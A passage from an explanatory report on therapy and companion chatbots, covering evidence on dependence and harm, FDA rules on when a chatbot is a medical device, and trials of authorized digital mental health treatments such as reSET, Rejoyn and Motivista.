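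### Emotional dependence

Most studies of dependence find that people who rely on chatbots emotionally are lonelier, more anxious or more depressed. Chatbots may isolate people, or people who are already isolated may turn to them.

Two studies in Diel and colleagues' review suggest that distress often comes before heavy use of chatbots or dependence on them. One surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The other randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using a chatbot and found no significant effect of the assignment, although people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. These are average results, so they could hide serious harm to a few people.

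Estimates of how many users are dependent vary with the definition of dependence. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76% showed light to moderate dependence on a questionnaire the researchers had designed. A result that high probably includes a good deal of ordinary habit. Researchers adapted many such scales from older ones for smartphones or social media and have yet to check them against clinical assessments. According to the same encyclopedia entry, OpenAI estimates that only about 0.15% of weekly users are so attached to ChatGPT that their mental health or relationships suffer.

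The harm is easiest to see when a chatbot shuts down, because the cause of the distress is fairly clear. Researchers interviewed 58 users of a companion chatbot called Soulmate after its maker shut it down. The users described losing it as much like the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Their grief also suggests that the companion had given them something they valued.

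### Users who say chatbots helped

Far more people report help than harm. In McBain and colleagues' survey of young Americans, only about 16 of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice didn't find it helpful, and unhelpful advice isn't necessarily harmful. But the survey had too few chatbot users to detect rare harms.

Surveys that ask chatbot users about bad experiences find many. One study in the Diel review asked 283 people with mental health problems about companion chatbots, and they described manipulation, reinforced false beliefs, social withdrawal and worsening symptoms. The study shows that such experiences occur, but not what share of all users have them. People who report benefits can also be harmed, since someone whose chatbot agrees with a delusion may sincerely call it helpful.

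Harm is also more likely than benefit to enter the public record. A family may sue after a death, but someone who decided against suicide after talking to a chatbot has no reason to file anything. News coverage adds to the imbalance. ICT&Health's *Generative AI and mental health* describes an analysis of 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises, which found that the coverage focused heavily on severe and emotional cases.

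### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people use chatbots for therapy or how many of them have been harmed, so the rate of harm is unknown. The 36 crises in those articles are only the cases that journalists covered, and most of ChatGPT's billion weekly users use it for other things. Dividing the first number by the second gives about one in 28 million, but this is not a reliable estimate of the rate.

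Clinical trials could supply both numbers, but they often don't report adverse events. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps did. Across 13 groups of app users, 6.7% of people got worse. Some of them would have got worse without an app, so this figure isn't the rate of harm caused by the apps.

Deaths raise the same problem of comparison. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's billion weekly users die by suicide at that rate, about 90,000 of them do so each year even if ChatGPT has no influence, and many will have used it shortly before. A suicide soon after a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, unless the content of the conversation suggests a link.

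But a real effect could also go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 900 deaths a year, scattered across many countries and too few to stand out in national statistics. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to link the companies' usage logs to health records and compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

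## When does US law treat a chatbot as a medical device?

Whether US law treats a chatbot as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A chatbot intended to treat a mental disorder is a device, even if it works badly, while one intended only to help people relax usually isn't. Device makers generally have to register with the FDA, follow quality rules and report certain injuries and malfunctions, and many need authorization before they can sell their devices. Companies whose chatbots aren't devices have none of these duties, so any harm their products cause may never enter an official record.

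### The definition of a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines devices as instruments, machines and similar articles with certain purposes. The most relevant purposes here are diagnosing "disease or other conditions" and curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) makes clear that software can be a device and that the definition covers psychiatric conditions.

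The word "mitigating" makes the definition broad enough to cover a chatbot meant to ease the symptoms of depression, even if the company doesn't promise a cure.

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an article from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, points out that the FDA may regulate a product as a medical device if one function is for diagnosis, even if another only supports a healthy lifestyle. For example, an app that combines a breathing timer with a screening test for depression isn't exempt from device law just because it includes the timer.

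### Evidence of intended use

A product's intended use is its purpose as shown by outward evidence. The regulation, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), refers to the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the product's labeling. The FDA can infer this intent from what they say and how they design and distribute the product.

Suppose a company calls its app "a companion for everyday stress". The app opens with the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and assigns exercises by severity, and the company advertises it to people searching for depression treatment. The design and advertising suggest that the app is intended for treatment, even though the slogan suggests wellness. The law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) lists other possible evidence of intended use, including internal company documents and a product's "well-known uses and abuses".

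A disclaimer is therefore only part of the evidence. Christian Espinosa, who runs a medical device cybersecurity consultancy, told TechInformed that "not medical advice" wording "will not save you" if the product acts as though it makes clinical judgments.

The hardest question is how much a company's knowledge counts. Under the regulation, knowing that people use its product for a purpose it doesn't advertise may be evidence of the company's intent, but doesn't automatically prove it. If a device is already authorized or exempt from review, its maker's knowledge that clinicians use it for another purpose isn't enough on its own to establish a new intended use. This exception doesn't mention unauthorized chatbots that people use on their own.

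### Healthy-lifestyle software and the wellness policy

In 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition of a device. Section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now excludes software functions for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", provided they are unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease or condition. This would exclude a mood diary for general reflection but not one for monitoring bipolar disorder.

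The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), reissued on January 6, 2026, to replace a 2019 version, explains how the agency applies this exclusion. As guidance, it describes the agency's current thinking and doesn't bind the FDA or companies. It defines a general wellness product as one that is intended only for general wellness and poses a low risk. The FDA says it doesn't intend to examine such products to decide whether they are devices.

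Most wellness claims concern subjects such as relaxation, stress, sleep or self-esteem and don't mention any disease. A company may also mention a chronic condition, but only to say that healthy choices "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and the link between the two must be generally accepted. The FDA gives the example of software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety. The policy doesn't cover claims that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder.

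A product isn't low risk if it is invasive or implanted, or if its technology could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA gives lasers and radiation as examples of such technology and doesn't mention conversation. None of the policy's nine example products is a chatbot. However, the FDA tells companies to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type. It regulates computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders, so a chatbot that delivers a full course of CBT may not count as low risk.

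The low-risk condition comes from FDA policy, not from the exclusion that Congress passed. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that software intended solely for a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to disease is excluded from the definition of a device. Evidence that such a chatbot is dangerous wouldn't be enough for the FDA to treat it as a device without evidence that its purpose is related to a disease or condition.

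The 2026 revision mainly concerns wearables. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains that the FDA had treated products that estimate blood pressure as inherently medical, and now looks more closely at their claims. Under a new passage about sensors, products don't qualify as general wellness products if their advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases. This restriction probably covers only sensor products, because applying it to all products would contradict the FDA's own anxiety example. If it did cover chatbots, generative ones would have trouble complying, because users can bring up any disease.

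### Enforcement discretion and the "Skill of the Day"

Some software meets the definition of a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules because the risk is low. This is called enforcement discretion. It gives companies less security than the exclusion in section 520(o), because the FDA can change its policy without an act of Congress.

One of the FDA's published examples is software that helps patients with diagnosed conditions, such as depression or obsessive compulsive disorder, maintain their coping skills by offering a "Skill of the Day" technique or an audio message that they can use when they feel more anxious. Another is software that sends reminders or motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction. None of the 19 examples describes an open-ended conversation.

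At a public meeting in November 2025, Gioia Guerrieri, the FDA's lead for digital behavioral health, compared three mental health apps in order of increasing risk (Guerrieri, 2025, *FDA Perspective*). According to Guerrieri, an app with daily motivational tips to reduce stress isn't a device, while a "Skill of the Day" app for people diagnosed with anxiety is under enforcement discretion. An app that provides computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders, alongside clinician-supervised treatment, is fully regulated.

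### Decision support for clinicians

The FDA also revised its guidance in January 2026 on clinical decision support software, which helps health care professionals decide on a patient's care, for instance by suggesting treatments. Section 520(o)(1)(E) excludes some of this software from the definition of a device. One condition for exclusion, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

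A chatbot that talks directly to patients can't meet this condition, because no professional reviews its advice before the patient gets it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to device software for patients and caregivers. A chatbot for patients can still qualify as healthy-lifestyle software. The decision support exclusion would be more useful to a company whose program suggests CBT exercises to therapists and shows them the basis for its suggestions.

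### One chatbot with three claims

Suppose a company has a generative chatbot that teaches breathing exercises and helps people question anxious thoughts. It tries three slogans without changing the software:

| Claim | Likely status | How sure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps you unwind" | Not a device | Fairly sure, if the design and other marketing match |
| "Helps people with an anxiety disorder practice coping skills" | Device, possibly under enforcement discretion | Unsure |
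| "Treats generalized anxiety disorder" | Regulated device | Almost certain |

A chatbot marketed with the claim "helps you unwind" is probably not a medical device, because the claim is about relaxation and mentions no disease. Similarly, the FDA does not consider software that plays music to "soothe and relax" people a device. The chatbot's status would be less certain if it asked users about symptoms of an anxiety disorder and chose exercises based on their answers.

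The coping skills claim names a disorder and the people who have it, so the chatbot probably no longer counts as healthy-lifestyle software. It resembles the "Skill of the Day" example, but that example only offers a technique or a recording to help patients maintain skills they presumably learned elsewhere. A generative chatbot can teach new skills, interpret a user's problems and give advice that nobody has checked. A scripted chatbot with a small set of exercises would have a better case for enforcement discretion. Rewording the claim to say that relaxation "may help living well with" anxiety might bring the chatbot within the wellness policy, but only if it does little more than encourage healthy habits.

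Treating generalized anxiety disorder clearly falls under section 201(h), even if the slogan adds "for wellness purposes only." The company would normally need authorization before selling the chatbot.

### Ash

Ash is harder to classify than these slogans because the evidence about its purpose is mixed. In slides for the FDA's advisers, Slingshot AI called it a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. The company said on its website that Ash isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders. Some of the design fits this description. In one exchange on the slides, Ash tells a user it isn't a therapist. In another, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks for advice about washing their hands while traveling, and Ash asks about the trip before offering any.

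Other evidence suggests that Ash is intended as treatment. *Slingshot AI Launches Ash* (Pennic, 2025) described it at its July 2025 launch as "the first AI designed for therapy", though it isn't clear whether the company chose those words. Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* reported that Slingshot AI's co-founder Neil Parikh hoped it might eventually widen access to support for people with problems like depression and anxiety. The company trained Ash on therapy data in "dozens of therapeutic styles and approaches". Hull and colleagues, whose lead researcher works for Slingshot AI, state in the title of their study that the chatbot reduces depression and anxiety.

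This evidence doesn't prove that Ash is a device. Intended uses can change, so the company's current claims should count for more than its launch publicity, and a chatbot trained on therapy data can still be sold for everyday stress. But the FDA could reasonably decide that Ash's techniques amount to treatment for the people who use it. The agency has not authorized Ash and apparently has not ruled publicly on its status, so Ash is on the US market as a wellness product by its maker's own classification.

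### A general-purpose chatbot used as a therapist

OpenAI doesn't sell ordinary ChatGPT as a treatment for mental disorders, and neither the company's general claims nor the product's basic design suggests a medical purpose. The best argument for calling it a medical device is that OpenAI knows some people use it while in crisis, since the company has estimated how many do.

The Petrie-Flom Center article applies a similar argument to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 for questions about health, including users' own medical records. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The article argues that people will predictably use it for diagnosis anyway, and that the lack of safeguards against this is a design choice that shows intent.

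OpenAI built ChatGPT Health for health questions, so the argument is stronger for it than for ordinary ChatGPT. Failing to prevent a use is weaker evidence of intent than building a feature for it. If knowing about a use were enough to establish intent, a video site would become a medical device once its owner learned that people with depression watched its relaxation videos. That rule would also give companies a reason not to study how distressed people use their products. A company that offers its own "therapist" character would find it harder to deny a medical purpose, because the name suggests one.

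In practice, the FDA has not regulated general-purpose chatbots as medical devices. The chair of its November 2025 advisory committee meeting said the meeting was "not focused on broadly available generative AI platforms", according to the transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). ChatGPT is probably not a device under the FDA's current approach, even when someone talks to it about panic attacks every night. The text of the regulation is less clear, and the FDA could use it to argue that ChatGPT is a device.

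### Should use matter more than the label?

Slingshot AI wants the FDA to keep applying its wellness policy to apps like Ash, and says that the benefits of access outweigh a "residual, low risk". The legal argument is that Congress deliberately excluded healthy-lifestyle software from device regulation and made no exception for conversational software. Self-help books also teach people to question anxious thoughts, but are not regulated as devices. *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, adds that wellness chatbots offer general coping skills and do not claim to treat a specific condition.

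The Society for Digital Mental Health says that companies with purpose-built products pay for clinical validation and safety testing, while general-purpose models remain freely available without either. If the FDA required authorization for Ash but not for ChatGPT, some users would probably switch to ChatGPT. Slingshot AI's slides include an example in which a user mentions a lost job and a breakup, then asks for the tallest building in Chicago. The general-purpose chatbot names the building, while Ash first asks whether the user is safe. The company chose the example, so it doesn't show that Ash is safer overall, but it illustrates how regulating only specialized products could leave some users less protected.

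Reason's argument about cost is less convincing. The $11,423 annual registration fee it cites is trivial for a company that has raised $93 million, although trials and FDA review would cost far more. Reason also says that chatbots don't treat any condition, but then defends them by citing Therabot's 51% reduction in depressive symptoms. Reducing depressive symptoms is close to the ordinary meaning of mitigating a disease, so a company that uses such results to sell its chatbot weakens its own claim that it offers only wellness.

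Critics say that a label gives the FDA too little information about what a chatbot does. Data & Society, a research institute that studies how people use technology, says in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. It argues that many developers choose words like "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid regulation, and that "wellness" does not reflect the risk of a product that delivers structured psychotherapy. This argument has a firm basis in the intended use regulation, which already allows the FDA to consider a product's design and known use as well as the developer's wording.

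Users' needs can also change while the label stays the same. Zuckerman (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, warned that people with common problems such as poor coping skills can unpredictably need professional help. Someone may download an app because of stress at work and become suicidal two months later. By then they may trust the chatbot and have told nobody else. Slingshot AI's own researchers found such users in real conversations with Ash, so the company can't treat the possibility as remote.

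The consumer group Public Citizen draws a similar conclusion. *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026), an article in its newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, calls the distinction between devices and wellness apps "increasingly uncertain" and reports that the group wants at least two good randomized trials before the FDA authorizes a psychotherapy chatbot. Requiring those trials would protect users of wellness chatbots only if the FDA first decided that those chatbots were devices.

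The critics are right that a product's label shouldn't decide whether it is a device, but the risk of a crisis doesn't show that a product is meant as treatment. A person can become suicidal while using a meditation app or talking to a running coach. That risk is a better argument for requiring crisis safeguards in all chatbots, including those that aren't devices. Zuckerman also said that the FDA lacks the resources to regulate every AI chatbot or wellness device. A narrower approach would be to treat a chatbot as a device when its design follows a course of treatment for a disorder, or when its maker markets it as reducing symptoms. The existing regulation seems to allow this, and most relaxation apps wouldn't count as devices.

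The FDA could settle much of this by explaining when a conversation based on CBT becomes treatment and how much weight it gives to how people are known to use a chatbot. It had published no such guidance by September 29, 2026, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker run by the maker of another wellness app.

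## Which digital mental health treatments has the FDA authorized?

The FDA has authorized about a dozen digital therapeutics for mental health. A digital therapeutic is software that treats a diagnosed condition and is regulated as a medical device. The main products take patients through set lessons, exercises or games, and none is a chatbot. In November 2025, the FDA counted more than 1,200 authorized devices that use AI, none of them for mental health.

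### Three classes and three routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices can go on sale without review. Class II devices carry moderate risk and usually have to meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices carry the highest risk. A company that needs permission to sell a device has three main routes:

| Route | Kind of device | What the company must show |
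|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, similar to a device already on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the existing one, called the predicate |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no predicate | Controls can provide reasonable assurance that this new type of device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence |

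A successful De Novo request creates a category that later products can enter through the 510(k) route. The FDA "clears" 510(k) devices and "approves" only devices that go through premarket approval, though news reports often call any authorization an approval.

### The regulation for computerized therapy

reSET, a program for people with drug problems, created the most important category here in 2017. The regulation, 21 CFR 882.5801, covers prescription software that provides a behavioral therapy for a specific psychiatric condition, alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, reproduces its special controls:

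1. The company must provide clinical data that describe a validated therapy for the disorder and validate the therapy as the software delivers it.
2. It must document and test the software, analyze its hazards and show that it carries out the therapy properly.
3. The labeling must explain how to use the product, summarize the clinical testing for physicians, and warn that the product is neither a standalone therapy nor a substitute for medication.

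The regulation sets no minimum benefit and doesn't specify a randomized trial. In her slides *Regulatory Considerations for Digital Mental Health Therapeutics* (2025), the FDA's Pamela Scott lists ineffective treatment, software failure and incorrect use as the risks that the regulation's controls address. The list doesn't include dangerous replies, which made sense for reSET because people had written all its lessons in advance. A chatbot offered as a standalone therapy wouldn't fit this category, so its maker would probably need a different route to authorization.

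### From reSET to Motivista

The table shows the main treatments and the dates of the FDA's decisions. All are in Class II.

| Product | Condition | Route | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| reSET | Substance use disorder | De Novo | September 14, 2017 |
| reSET-O | Opioid use disorder | 510(k) | December 10, 2018 |
| Somryst | Chronic insomnia | 510(k) | March 23, 2020 |
| EndeavorRx | ADHD in children | De Novo | June 15, 2020 |
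| Rejoyn | Major depressive disorder | 510(k) | March 30, 2024 |
| MamaLift Plus | Postpartum depression | 510(k) | April 22, 2024 |
| EndeavorOTC | ADHD in adults | 510(k) | June 14, 2024 |
| Sleepio | Insomnia | 510(k) | August 5, 2024 |
| Daylight (sold as DaylightRx) | Generalized anxiety disorder | 510(k) | August 30, 2024 |
| Prismira | ADHD in adults | 510(k) | June 13, 2025 |
| Motivista | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia | 510(k) | July 30, 2026 |

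The FDA database confirms the authorization date for reSET-O, and an FDA order (2024) confirms the date for EndeavorRx. RegDataLab's *SAP — Computerized Behavioral Therapy Device For Depressive Disorders* gives the date for MamaLift Plus, and Innolitics has the record for Daylight.

reSET shows how little these programs resemble a conversation. It has 61 therapy lessons, mostly text, on subjects such as refusing drugs and recognizing negative thoughts. Patients work through the 31 core lessons in order. After most lessons they take a short quiz, and they must answer each question correctly three times to finish it. They can then spin a virtual wheel for rewards, which a clinic may turn into real ones. A patient who feels sleepless and useless can log a craving and its trigger, and a clinician can see the entry on a dashboard, but the patient can't discuss the feeling with the program.

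Comstock's *Pear Therapeutics gets de novo FDA clearance for reSET* reports that reSET was the first software-only treatment the FDA had cleared with claims to improve outcomes in a disease. In its main trial, 507 people received either standard outpatient treatment or a desktop version of reSET with two fewer hours of face-to-face therapy a week. In the last four weeks of the 12-week trial, 29.7% of the reSET group were abstinent, compared with 16.0% of the standard-treatment group. The difference is large, especially since the reSET group had less face-to-face therapy. But participants knew which treatment they had, and only the reSET group could earn rewards for finishing lessons and passing drug tests, so the trial can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the rewards.

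### The Rejoyn trial

Rejoyn, the first of these products for major depressive disorder, is for adults who already take an antidepressant. Over six weeks, the user completes 18 short CBT lessons and 18 sessions of a memory exercise that involves recognizing emotions on faces. Text messages reinforce the lessons. Unlike reSET, Rejoyn has no clinician dashboard and can't alert the prescriber if a patient gets worse.

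Otsuka, which makes Rejoyn, describes the app's main trial, Mirai, in a summary the FDA (2024) published with its clearance letter. Researchers randomly assigned 386 adults with major depressive disorder to Rejoyn or a sham app. All were taking antidepressants, and 86% were women. The sham had no CBT lessons, and its memory exercise used shapes instead of faces but took the same time and attention. The researchers hid the hypothesis from participants. These precautions address a weakness of most chatbot trials, in which everyone knows who got the treatment.

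The main outcome was the six-week change in score on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), a 60-point scale that a trained assessor completes after an interview. The main analysis included the 354 people who completed at least one session and had at least one later assessment. Participants started at about 28 on the MADRS and 15 on the PHQ-9.

| Average fall in depression score | Rejoyn | Sham | Difference | P value |
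|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADRS at week 6, main analysis | 9.03 | 7.25 | 1.78 | 0.057 |
| MADRS at week 6, all 386 people | 8.78 | 6.66 | 2.12 | 0.021 |
| PHQ-9 at week 6, main-analysis group | 6.68 | 5.10 | 1.58 | 0.003 |
| MADRS at week 10, main-analysis group | 10.96 | 9.93 | 1.03 | Not given |

The researchers had set a significance threshold of 0.049 in advance, so Rejoyn missed its main endpoint. Otsuka acknowledges this in its summary but emphasizes the analysis of everyone randomized, in which the difference was significant. Statisticians usually prefer to include everyone, and here leaving people out made Rejoyn look slightly worse. But the researchers had to estimate scores for people with no follow-up, and a company that can choose between two analyses afterwards has two chances to find a significant difference.

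The effect was small whichever analysis is used. The confidence intervals imply an effect size of about 0.2 on the MADRS in either analysis and about 0.3 on the PHQ-9. In the main analysis, the sham group improved about 80% as much as the Rejoyn group. By week 10, a month after treatment ended, the difference between the groups had shrunk to about a point. The summary says that the effect "persisted", but also that this difference was not clinically significant.

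Otsuka also calculated how many people improved by at least eight points, a threshold it chose after the trial. Among Rejoyn's users, 50.3% reached it, compared with 44.9% of those given the sham. The summary describes Rejoyn's users as 24% more likely to reach the threshold, but 24% is the difference in odds. Their probability of reaching it was 12% higher, and the confidence interval includes the possibility of no difference.

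Investigators attributed no adverse events to Rejoyn, and clinically important suicidality was no more common with Rejoyn than with the sham treatment.

### The Motivista trial

Motivista, formerly CT-155, is for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as low motivation, loss of pleasure and social withdrawal. Antipsychotic drugs mainly treat hallucinations and delusions. Click Therapeutics applied for clearance in December 2025, and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the decision date as July 30, 2026. The company announced the clearance on October 5, so some reports date it to October.

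The program lasts 16 weeks and includes 44 lessons, 17 goals, daily check-ins, and personalized messages. It also includes a process for building a "digital working alliance", so its designers tried to create something like a therapeutic alliance without open conversation.

The company's summary, published by the FDA (2026), describes CONVOKE, a trial of 457 adults with moderate to severe negative symptoms who had taken stable doses of antipsychotics for at least 12 weeks. Half used Motivista and half used a control app designed for similar daily use. An interviewer rated their motivation and pleasure on a nine-item scale. Scores improved by 6.8 points with Motivista and 4.2 with the control, a difference of 2.6 points (P = 0.0003), so the trial met its main endpoint.

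*FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reports an effect size of 0.36 and a "62% relative improvement". The percentage means that the Motivista group improved 62% more than the control group, not that symptoms fell by 62%. The control group improved by 4.2 points, which pharmaphorum's *Click claims FDA okay for first-in-class schizophrenia DTx* (2026) mistakenly reports as the app's advantage.

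The control group used its app on 72% of days and the Motivista group on 61%, so the control was probably credible. One Motivista user had two brief episodes of worsening psychosis, which the investigator considered possibly related to the app. Seven people using Motivista and four using the control app reported suicidal thoughts or behavior, too few to show a difference. The trial excluded people with recent suicidal plans or prominent hallucinations and delusions, and only four participants were aged 18 to 21. The clearance still covers that age group because the FDA accepted evidence from older adults and other treatments.

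### Is the evidence too thin?

Critics of these clearances argue that companies can satisfy the FDA without showing a benefit that patients would notice. One example is EndeavorRx, a video game for children with ADHD. According to Innolitics, children who played it improved by 0.93 on a computerized attention test, compared with 0.03 in a control group, but the differences in ratings of symptoms and daily impairment were not significant. Researcher Michelle Colder Carras, quoted in PsychiatryOnline, asked whether the game would "really make a difference in how children function with family or friends". The only benefit listed on the FDA's label is better attention as measured by a computer test.

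The 510(k) route can also let a new product rely on weak evidence for an earlier one. The FDA cleared Rejoyn by comparing it with reSET, a program for drug use, and then cleared Motivista, a schizophrenia program, by comparing it with Rejoyn. In each case, the agency accepted that the two products had the same intended use because both delivered computerized therapy for a psychiatric disorder. The risk is smaller in this category because the special controls require each company to provide clinical data for its own product.

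Public Citizen wants at least two good trials of any psychotherapy chatbot and suggests comparing the chatbot with licensed therapists or drug treatment, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. Rejoyn and Motivista each relied on one large trial, although two earlier studies had tested Rejoyn's memory exercise. Neither large trial compared the product with licensed therapists or drug treatment.

The FDA responds that these products are low-risk additions to ordinary care. When it authorized EndeavorRx, Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device center, called the game a "non-drug option" for children, according to RAPS's *First video game based treatment gets go ahead*. The agency also expects trials to use a demanding comparison. Because people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, the FDA says studies typically use a sham or active control that matches the product in everything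 but the therapy.

This reply is partly persuasive because Rejoyn's advantage of 1.6 points on the PHQ-9 came against a convincing sham, whereas generative chatbots have shown benefits that large only against waitlists or no treatment. Some chatbots faced a harder test, though. Limbic's was compared with a workbook that contained real CBT, while Rejoyn's sham contained none. Clearance doesn't establish a large or lasting benefit, as the critics say, but it does mean that someone outside the company has examined the trial and that the public can read a summary of the results, including a missed endpoint.

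### Breakthrough designation

Companies sometimes advertise a Breakthrough Device designation, which is easy to mistake for authorization. The FDA gives it to devices that might provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The company gets more frequent contact with reviewers and priority review of its application to sell the device. The designation doesn't permit sales or lower the standard for authorization, and a company can receive it before finishing its main trial.

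The FDA granted breakthrough device designation to a version of Woebot for postpartum depression in 2021, and to Wysa in 2022 for adults with chronic musculoskeletal pain who also had depression or anxiety. It has authorized neither chatbot. Designation is not proof that a treatment works, and a later trial of Woebot among new mothers found no significant effect on depression.

By contrast, the FDA cleared Motivista after a successful trial. *Click Therapeutics and Boehringer Ingelheim Announce FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (Click Therapeutics, 2024) had announced the product's designation two and a half years earlier, in January 2024.

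### Pear's bankruptcy and Woebot's closure

Authorization hasn't guaranteed commercial success. Pear Therapeutics, which made reSET, reSET-O and Somryst, went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $1.6 billion and filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers that wouldn't pay for the products even though doctors prescribed them. Buyers paid about $6 million for Pear's assets, with PursueCare, an addiction treatment company, acquiring reSET and reSET-O.

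Woebot Health never received FDA authorization for its chatbot. It shut down the app on June 30, 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Alison Darcy, the founder, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She said that large language models had made the problem harder because the agency hadn't worked out how to regulate them.

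Darcy's explanation is plausible, since Woebot had to pay for trials of its scripted chatbot while newer competitors could sell generative ones as wellness products. But regulation may not have been the only obstacle, because Woebot's results in postpartum depression, the use for which it had the Breakthrough designation, would have been weak evidence for an application.

Motivista's prospects are also uncertain. Boehringer Ingelheim, the drug company that helped develop the app, gave up its commercial rights in 2026 but promised to help fund the launch, pharmaphorum reports. Click is now urging insurers and state Medicaid programs to cover the app, according to Kuntz.

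### Medicare payment and the TEMPO pilot

Medicare, the US insurance program for people over 65 and some disabled people, has partly addressed the payment problem by creating codes and payment rates for digital mental health treatment (Sidley, *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices*, 2025). Since January 2025, clinicians have been able to bill for supplying a device authorized under 21 CFR 882.5801 and for the time they spend each month managing its use. In 2026, Medicare extended the codes to digital treatments for ADHD. The device must be part of a clinician's treatment plan, so a wellness chatbot that someone downloads on their own doesn't qualify. The codes came too late for Pear, and there is still no national price for the device itself, so companies are unsure what they will earn.

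The FDA is also testing a way for companies to offer devices to patients before authorization. It announced the TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) in December 2025 and began taking statements of interest in January 2026. The agency planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas, including behavioral health. A chosen manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization, while the company collects patient data and reports them to the agency. Its device must be used within ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays health care providers according to patients' results.

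The FDA had also relaxed its rules for psychiatric apps before TEMPO, in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. TEMPO could let a company in Woebot's position earn income while gathering evidence. But being selected for the pilot doesn't mean a product is authorized, and data from ordinary care usually lack a comparison group. Without one, even the sham app in the Rejoyn trial would have appeared to work.

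## What would the FDA want from a generative therapy chatbot?

The FDA has not published requirements specific to generative therapy chatbots. The best guide to what it might ask for is the advice of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that met online on November 6, 2025. FDA staff described an imaginary chatbot, then a series of riskier versions, and asked the committee what evidence each would need. The agency doesn't have to follow the committee's advice.

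### A prescription chatbot for adults

The imaginary product comes from the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the briefing paper for the meeting. It uses a large language model to imitate a conversation with a therapist, and treats major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 or older who are not in therapy. A clinician prescribes it, and the patient uses it alone at home. The example patient is sometimes tearful from stress and keeps refusing therapy, but is willing to try software.

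The committee was most comfortable with this version. Members thought it could shorten waits and identify people who need more care, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). They also saw many risks: missed signs of self-harm, invented advice, biases repeated across thousands of patients, leaks of private conversations and overuse. Depressed patients often have an anxiety disorder or a drug problem too, which the chatbot might not be authorized to treat. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist on the committee, said that using a phone app against a crisis that phone apps had helped cause "should give us pause" (McKay, *A New Mental Health Rx?*, 2025).

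Before the chatbot went on sale, the committee wanted to see:

- a trial with a stronger comparison than a waitlist
- few exclusions, so that the trial includes people at real risk
- measures of daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores
- a count of the emergencies that the chatbot missed
- use under a clinician's supervision first, with more independence only if the results justify it.

Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that companies should work out how much use is helpful and how much is too much, and should test the chatbot on simulated patients to find its limits. The Therabot trial, which used a waitlist, would not have met the first of these demands.

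Committee members wanted close monitoring after authorization, limits on time spent in the app and a button that connects the patient to a person with one tap. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist on the committee, also wanted regular reports on his patients, because "I'm the one who wrote the prescription" (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*). The FDA didn't require such reports for Rejoyn.

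### Sale without a prescription

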